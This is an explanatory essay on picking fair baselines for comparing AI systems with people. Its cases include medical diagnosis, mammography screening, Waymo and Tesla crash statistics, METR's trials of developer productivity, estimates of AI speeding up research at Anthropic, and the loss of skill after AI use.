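In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved 85.5% of a set of very difficult medical cases, compared with 20% for experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with access to the full case file supplied the results. A second language model judged the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

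The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no limit on time or tests, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They weren't allowed to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) say the doctors also worked without colleagues or textbooks.

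In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that these resources are central to modern medicine. They also think 21 generalists are too few to represent doctors, and point out that the journal picks its cases because they are unusual.

Microsoft's researchers did not let the doctors use search engines, because the cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer, and because some search engines add AI-generated summaries. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure what doctors can do on their own, which King and Nori call "raw human performance". They accept that the result is only a first approximation, because generalists might refer such patients to specialists. They also ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

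The worry about leaked answers is reasonable, but the researchers could have addressed it with a narrower ban that let the doctors use an offline textbook or discuss each case in pairs. Measuring unaided ability is legitimate, but a doctor treating a patient with a mysterious illness can normally look things up. The small sample is a weaker objection. The doctors made 764 diagnoses between them, and even the best of them solved only 41% of their cases, so chance can't explain the gap. The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, but that can't explain the gap either, because the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

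The study also contains a stronger comparator than the doctors, OpenAI's o3 model working without the panel.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references or colleagues | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, a cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, the most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO's best score, 85.5%, was about 66 percentage points higher than the doctors' and 7 points higher than that of o3 alone with minimal instructions. Microsoft said that MAI-DxO was more accurate and cheaper than doctors. That is true of the cheaper setting, but the best-scoring setting cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did.

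Later research only partly answers the objections. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) again tested clinicians without references or tools, and included only nine of them. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) used 150 primary-care cases, which are closer to a generalist's normal work. On the 97 simplest cases, an AI system called Doctorina ranked the right diagnosis first 83.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for physicians. On the 15 most complex, it did so 80.0% of the time, compared with 36.7% for physicians. The gap grew from about 20 points to about 43, which supports the objection that very difficult cases exaggerate the difference, although the AI system also led on the simple cases.

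Doctors had more of their normal tools in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a randomised trial of a system called RaDaR. Each doctor diagnosed five cases from memory, then looked at the same cases again. For the second look, one group had the internet and the other had the internet and RaDaR. This design separates what the internet adds to a doctor's memory from what RaDaR adds to the internet. A second look may help by itself, but both groups get one, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between them. According to *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), an earlier system called AMIE helped clinicians draw up better lists of possible diagnoses than conventional search tools did.

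Microsoft's 20% is still a poor estimate of how often doctors would solve such cases in practice. It is most accurate for a generalist in a remote clinic with no specialist to call, one of the settings where Nori and colleagues think the system could help most.

### One radiologist or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. Germany and many other countries require two to read it independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. An AI system that performs better than one radiologist may not perform better than two reading independently.

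*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, a 2020 Google study by McKinney and colleagues, tested one system on stored mammograms from the United States and Britain. Compared with the original American readings, the system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 points. In Britain, the reductions were only 1.2 and 2.7 points.

These British figures compare the AI system with the first reader alone, so Britain's use of a second reader does not explain the difference. Differences in the patients, the time between screenings and the radiologists' experience are more likely explanations. The study also compared the AI system with the joint decision of the British readers, but showed only that the system was not much worse. A British hospital that already paid for two readers therefore had no evidence that the system on its own would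 find more cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI-supported group or to a control group in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

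*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those that screening missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years.

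Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

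The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" these cancers by 12% overstates the certainty. The trial was designed to show that AI support wouldn't raise the number by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The statistical evidence for a rise in the share of cancers found is stronger.

This is strong evidence for a country that uses two readers, because it shows AI can replace much of the second reader's work without a large loss of safety. An American clinic with one reader would save far less labour. The closest evidence for such a clinic is AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a single-reading programme, where AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI, AI-STREAM and a third study into one average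 but advises against using the average, because the three studies asked different questions.

The setting in which radiologists read the images also matters. In reader studies, radiologists interpret a selected set of mammograms for an experiment. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI clearly outperformed radiologists in such studies. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening programmes, the two performed about equally well. Radiologists may do worse in an experiment because no patient depends on the answer and they lack information they would normally have, such as a woman's earlier mammograms.

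### Human drivers on the same streets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates how often human drivers would have crashed over the 271 million miles its fleet has covered. It relies on an estimate because nobody can ask a random sample of drivers to cover the same distance. Waymo explains the method on its *Safety Impact* page.

Researchers calculate the human crash rate from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have since calculated separate human crash rates for freeways.

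The crashes being compared must also be of the same kind. Federal rules have required Waymo to report even very minor contact, whereas human drivers rarely call the police over a scratched bumper. The main comparisons are therefore limited to crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported human rate for these crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures.

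Human and AI crash rates should also use the same unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would be 24% better than human drivers on that measure, but would appear 32% worse if its rate were compared with the number of crashes per million miles.

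By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any injury. The second figure varies by city:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
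| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |

Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco. Their reduction relative to human drivers still looks much smaller in Phoenix, because human drivers there have less than a third as many injury crashes per mile as those in San Francisco.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers who work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), matched the crashes in another way. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their answer was yes or possibly for only 22%. By this measure, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

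The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo finds its largest reduction. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and they use different human baselines. The IIHS baseline covers a wider urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but Collision Repair Mag notes that this was based on only about 555,000 Waymo miles. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one Waymo crash more or less would have changed the result substantially.

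Another difference, which is harder to correct, is that a human-driven car always has someone in it, while 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that driverless cars' crashes were less likely to injure someone than human drivers' crashes, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this difference. An evaluator should remove that effect to measure how well the software drives, but keep it to measure how many people get hurt, since an empty seat does prevent an injury. Teoh and colleagues add that this benefit could shrink or disappear if robotaxis put more traffic on the roads.

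### Newer cars, attentive drivers and perfection

Waymo's usual baseline includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars. This is the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes road safety today, because all of them are on the road. Teoh and colleagues treat how well a human could drive as a separate question.

A stricter baseline is a person driving a new car with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports insurance claims from Waymo's first 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with only the latest generation of those cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than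 human-driven cars overall, but Waymo's advantage was so large that the stricter baseline barely reduced it.

A driver who is sober and watching the road is an even stricter baseline. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in simulations, but says it can't calculate a real-world crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall to 64%. They would match Waymo if their rate were 82% below average.

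Waymo fails if the standard is perfection, because its injury rate implies about 182 crashes in which somebody was hurt, regardless of fault. Even a perfect driver couldn't have prevented all of them, because other drivers sometimes run into a stationary car. In the IIHS data, Waymo's car was hit from behind in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road safety officials complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

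Being safer than people on average may not be enough. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that law and ethics matter as well as the total number of injuries. For example, the total could fall while one group becomes worse off. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' only for crashes with cyclists. But that finding was based on three crashes, and Waymo's much larger dataset shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

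### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. Teslarati reports Tesla's figures for a year of driving in North America. Cars using FSD had one major collision every 5.3 million miles. Tesla's page offers several comparators:

| Comparator | Miles per major collision | Distance with FSD is |
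|---|---|---|
| Average American car | 660,000 | 8.0 times as long |
| Tesla driven manually, no active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times as long |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,176,000 | 2.4 times as long |

The last row is the relevant one for a Tesla owner deciding whether to switch FSD on, because the car will have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, either way. The first row mixes the effect of FSD with the effect of owning a modern car. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car in Tesla's comparison is more than 12 years old. Tesla says that limitations in the government data could make the American average too high or too low.

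Even the last row doesn't show that FSD caused the difference, since drivers choose when to use it. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, showed how much this can matter for Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system. In Tesla's reports from 2018 to 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas with only active safety features. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven with only active safety features. A large study of American drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

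Suppose that Autopilot made no difference at all. Setting the freeway crash rate to 1, the ratio of the two crash rates would be

(0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01) = 1.07 / 1.71 = 0.63.

A system with no safety benefit would therefore have seemed to prevent 37% of crashes, only because people used it on safer roads. Goodall's full calculation reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%. He also found that adjusting for driver age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11% in a comparison with the general public, because Tesla owners included fewer people in the riskiest age groups.

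More recent figures hold up better. In July 2026, Tesla claimed that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving in five European countries, according to Thai (2026). EVwire gives the numbers by type of road:

| | FSD | Manual driving with active safety |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0 collisions in 41.9 million km | 88 in 429.3 million km |
| Other roads | 6 in 23.8 million km | 368 in 514.5 million km |

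At the manual collision rates, the FSD cars would have had 8.6 collisions on highways and 17.0 on other roads. That total of 25.6 is 4.3 times the 6 they actually had. Road type explains some of the advantage, but much less than it did for Autopilot. With only six collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 12. Drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather or difficult traffic, in which case the riskiest driving would be counted as manual. For North America, Tesla's *Article 39* page reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manual driving with active safety, depending on road type.

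A mismatched baseline can also make Tesla look bad. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, which is four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The two rates may not count the same events, because the robotaxi rate appears to come from crashes reported to the government and the human rate from Tesla's records of its customers' cars. The robotaxi rate is also based on only 14 crashes.

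### People and AI together

Tesla's FSD figures describe a team, because the driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused. So do those from MASAI, where radiologists worked with AI. A team can be compared with the person alone, the AI system alone or whichever of the two is better. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives the strictest version as a formula:

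C = w − max(w<sub>H</sub>, w<sub>AI</sub>).

Here *w* is the team's performance, w<sub>H</sub> is the person's and w<sub>AI</sub> is the AI system's. If C is positive, the team does better than either could alone. If C is negative, one of them would do better alone.

Heydari cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that covered 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did substantially better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better. The results varied widely between tasks.

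An invented example shows how both can be true. A doctor and an AI system each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 75 and both are wrong about 5. They disagree about the other 20, and the AI system is right about 15 of these and the doctor about 5. The doctor alone therefore gets 80 right, and the AI system gets 90.

| How the doctor settles the 20 disagreements | Correct diagnoses |
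|---|---|
| Always trusts their own judgement | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 85 on average |
| Always trusts the AI system | 90 |
| Always picks the right answer | 95 |

The doctor who tosses a coin to settle the 20 disagreements gets five more diagnoses right than without the AI system, so the system would count as a success in a study with the unaided doctor as its baseline. But the doctor and the AI system together still make five more mistakes than the AI system would alone. To beat the AI system, the doctor has to settle more than 15 of the disagreements correctly, which people find difficult. Heydari describes research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

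The best score a person and an AI system can reach together depends on how often the person is right when the system is wrong. In the primary-care study of Doctorina, all five AI systems tested gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician did too. The physicians could therefore have corrected the diagnosis in at most one of the eight, although they may have been able to correct more among the 27 cases that Doctorina itself got wrong.

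The evidence from breast screening is more encouraging. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists without it, while AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

*AppSci-Bench*, from November 2026, comes close to comparing a human-AI team with AI alone. People who were allowed to use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, built the same business tools as an AI agent working by itself. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model. On most tasks, the better of two people beat the agent's average over three attempts. That would usually happen even if people and the agent were equally good, because it compares the best human attempt with an average agent attempt. Across all attempts, *AppSci-Bench*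 found neither side consistently ahead.

If the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis, a hospital can't use AI alone, even if that would be the better option, so it should compare doctors working with AI to what it does now. Heydari treats the MASAI trial as this type of comparison because it shows that one way of organising screening works better than another, but not that radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone.

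Where AI is allowed to work alone, leaving that option out of the comparison can hide a loss. In the invented hospital, the junior doctor misses 100 fractures a year alone and 60 with the AI tool. If the tool missed 80 on its own, the two together would miss 20 fewer than either would alone. But if the tool missed only 50, the doctor would be adding 10 misses a year by overruling it at the wrong times, and the hospital wouldn't discover this by comparing the team only with the doctor.

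## Measuring the alternative when it is changing or already includes AI

In real workplaces, the baseline often changes, unlike the invented hospital's fixed 100 missed fractures a year. Staff start using chatbots before their employer has bought one, companies release new models every few months, and people who have worked with AI for a year may have become better or worse at working without it. If an evaluator spends a year measuring the alternative, the result can be out of date by the time it is finished.

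### Four ways to estimate what would have happened

Evaluators can estimate the counterfactual from four main sources.

| Source of the estimate | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised group working at the same time | The effect of offering the tool to these people for these tasks | People refuse to take part, or the comparison group uses AI anyway |
| The same people before they had the tool | How much changed | Something else changed in the same months |
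| A past trend, extended forward | Whether things are moving faster than before | The answer depends on when the trend starts, and AI may not be the cause |
| People's own estimates | What people believe, including about work nobody else can observe | They have to imagine work they didn't do |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a randomised trial wherever one is feasible, because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. The evaluator still has to decide what the comparison group gets, which could be no tool, another tool, standard practice, or a copy of the product with the AI switched off. The copy is useful if the product also has a better screen layout, which might save time even without the AI. Under the guidelines, evaluators should also record people's skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups.

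The biggest threat to such a trial is often contamination, the use of the tested technology, or one like it, by people in the comparison group. This is hard to prevent when anyone can open a chatbot in another browser tab. Let *a* be the share of the AI group that uses AI, and *c* the share of the comparison group that does. If AI saves every user the same amount of time, *s*, the trial will show an average saving of

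(a − c) × s.

Suppose AI saves 30 minutes per task, and 90% of the AI group and 40% of the comparison group use it. Usage differs by 50 percentage points, so the trial shows a saving of 0.5 × 30 = 15 minutes. An evaluator who has tracked AI use, for example with activity logs or screen recordings, can divide 15 by 0.5 to recover the 30. This works only if group assignment affects people's speed just by changing whether they use AI, and the result applies only to people whose AI use depended on their group. The guidelines therefore make the plain comparison of the two groups the main result and use the adjusted figure as a check.

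But 15 minutes can also be the right answer. If 40% of a company's staff already use a free chatbot that is just as good, the company gains 15 minutes per task by buying licences and raising use to 90%. The 30 minutes is what AI gains someone who would otherwise work without it. Contamination distorts an estimate of that 30-minute effect, but for the company, staff's existing AI use is part of current practice.

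Before-and-after figures can exaggerate a benefit, as they did with the AI scribes at UCLA, where the doctors without a scribe got faster too. Extending a past trend corrects for some of the exaggeration. If the hospital's junior doctors missed 120, 110 and 100 fractures in three successive years, the trend predicts 90 for the next year. If they miss only 60 with the tool, its estimated benefit is then 30 avoided misses instead of 40. But this method doesn't correct for other new changes, such as better X-ray machines.

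Asking people how much time AI saves them is the cheapest method, but they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. In the best-known test of such guesses, they were inaccurate.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran that test between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

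That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to experts on familiar code. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
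| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have slowed the developers down at first and later sped them up, although both later intervals include zero effect. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the real speed-up is probably larger.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI. They probably expected the most from AI, so the trial likely lost the users with the most to gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

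Even the developers who took part chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

An invented example with those numbers shows how this hides a benefit. A developer has ten tasks. Six of them take 10 hours each, with or without AI. The other four each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 140 hours to 68, or by 51%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will find no effect. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate for those six tasks, but it can't correct for the omission of the other four.

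Unfinished tasks cause a similar problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If people give up on the hardest tasks, the ones they finish without AI are easier than average, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

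METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the productivity effect. That is plausible for the time these tasks take, but the time saved can exceed the value gained. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a small program in 1 hour that would have taken 10 hours by hand. If the program is worth only 2 hours of the developer's time, nobody would have built it without AI. The alternative was no program, so the gain is the 2 hours of value minus the 1 hour of work, or 1 hour rather than 9. Some developers told METR that they now attempt different kinds of tasks because of AI, so a trial that timed all of those tasks with and without AI could overstate the benefit.

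The improvement between the two trials itself comes from a before-and-after comparison of all sixteen original developers with the ten who agreed to come back. It fits with what METR heard in interviews, but it can't show how much faster AI had made anyone by early 2026.

METR is considering several replacements, each with a weakness. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks prevents them from holding any back, but the tasks are no longer their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing removes the temptation to pick tasks, but even more developers may refuse to take part, and the estimate is less precise. Short, better-paid trials seem the most promising, since many developers who won't give up AI for months would probably do so for a week if paid enough.

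### What METR has measured since

METR has since turned to evidence that doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, asking separately how much faster AI tools had made them and how much more value they produced with the tools. Asking both questions addresses the problem of programs that nobody would have built without AI. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

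METR has been more critical of a staff survey that the AI company Anthropic used in a report on the risks of automating AI research. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers.

Records of work avoid the guessing, but they need a baseline too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher there can produce. The calculation assumes that code is no more verbose than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reason to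 doubt the assumption is that when METR gave an AI agent some of the tasks from its first trial, the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review (METR, 2025). Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer be true, but someone would have to check a sample of the merged code to find out.

METR also tests what AI agents can do by themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

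### A past trend as the baseline

No AI company can be compared with an otherwise identical company that does the same research without AI, so METR used Anthropic's own past as the baseline when it estimated how much AI was speeding up research there. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise METR. The estimate relies on an index that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

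Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

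Progress was already unusually fast during METR's reference period. Epoch AI, the research group whose index Anthropic adapted, found that progress across the industry sped up by 90% in April 2024, a month after that period begins. If the two indexes are comparable, Anthropic is now progressing about 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 times as fast as the industry did in the two years before April 2024. The 2024 speedup coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. A new way of training models can apparently almost double the pace of progress, so another one could explain part of the latest speedup.

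Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in a newspaper article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That baseline, November 2025, falls after the end of METR's reference period. If the speed-up had already begun by then, a comparison with that month would give a smaller number than a comparison with METR's period.

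According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025.

This guess shows why a past trend isn't quite the same as a counterfactual. If the old pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without that additional help, because other things have improved too. Today's pace is therefore about 1.7 times the counterfactual pace, although it is twice the old one. But developers were already using AI coding agents during 2025, so the old pace includes some help from AI, and the benefit would be larger compared with having no AI at all.

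Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Public evidence therefore supports the doubling better than the 80%.

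The choice of method can affect safety, because companies use estimates like these to decide when to take extra precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

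A steady trend doesn't prove that AI isn't helping, either. Suppose another company's models have improved at the same rate for years, and the company concludes that AI isn't speeding up its research. If the easy improvements are running out, progress might have slowed without AI, and the steady trend would hide AI's benefit. The starting date also matters. If the trend begins after April 2024, and the company had sped up along with the rest of the industry, "no speed-up" means the company has kept up a pace almost double its earlier one.

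A company could get a better answer by randomly assigning some research teams to use last year's model instead of the newest one for a few weeks at a time. Comparing them with the other teams would show what the newer model adds, and researchers might accept this more readily than working without AI. The experiment would miss benefits that take longer to appear, and teams that share code would affect each other's results.

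### When the alternative gets worse

A tool can also appear to improve because people are getting worse at working without it. Heydari gives a numerical case, with performance measured in points:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI | 90 | 85 |
| People without AI | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Gain over people without AI | 10 | 15 |
| Gain over people or AI alone, whichever is better | 10 | 10 |

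The benefit of AI seems to have grown from 10 points to 15, although people who use it now do worse than before. Write *w* for performance with AI and *b* for the baseline. The change in the gap between them is

(change in w) − (change in b) = −5 − (−10) = +5.

The gap grows whenever the baseline falls faster than performance with AI. The last row makes the stricter comparison, using the same formula as for human-AI teams. It doesn't show this false improvement because AI alone has become better than people alone, so the baseline stops falling at 75. But it doesn't show the decline either, so an evaluator has to compare the 90 with the 85 to see it.

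Taking the AI away for a day would show that people now score 70 unaided, but not what they would have scored after a year of practice without it. If they would have stayed at 80, their current score of 85 with the AI means the tool's benefit is now 5 points, half of what it was at first. If practice would have taken them to 87, the tool has made them 2 points worse, even with the AI switched on. Finding out which is closer requires measuring people who haven't used the tool.

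Heydari describes an education experiment in which students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, but later did worse without it than a comparison group that had never had it. A version with guidance from teachers largely avoided this loss, so the damage came from how the students used the model rather than the model itself.

The best-known medical example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Four clinics had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

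| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the clinics introduced it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before the clinics had AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The table also shows that whether the tool looks helpful or harmful depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than the same doctors' unaided rate in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their unaided rate before the clinics had AI. Chance could explain either of these smaller differences, but a hospital that made only the first comparison would have no reason to suspect a problem.

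Critics doubted that AI had caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, with no group of doctors who never used it, so other changes over that period could explain the fall. Three months also seems short for specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the system was off, which would be easier to reverse. The study gives good reason to look for skill loss but is weak evidence of how much there is.

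A hospital group could look for loss of skill by introducing a tool to its hospitals in stages, in random order. The hospitals still waiting would show how unaided skill changes without the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists loss of skill and over-reliance among the harms that evaluators should name in advance and measure the same way in both groups. It adds that some harms may appear only after long use or after the tool is removed, which a trial of a few weeks would miss.

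How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often people have to manage without the tool. Suppose that people in Heydari's case would have stayed at 80 without AI. They now score 85 with the tool and 70 when it is unavailable. If it is unavailable for a share *q* of the time, their average is

85(1 − q) + 70q = 85 − 15q,

which is better than 80 as long as *q* is below one third. Few tools fail that often. The average can still mislead if failures come at the worst moments, for example when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers and brings in emergency patients from elsewhere.

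### When "no AI" stops being a real option

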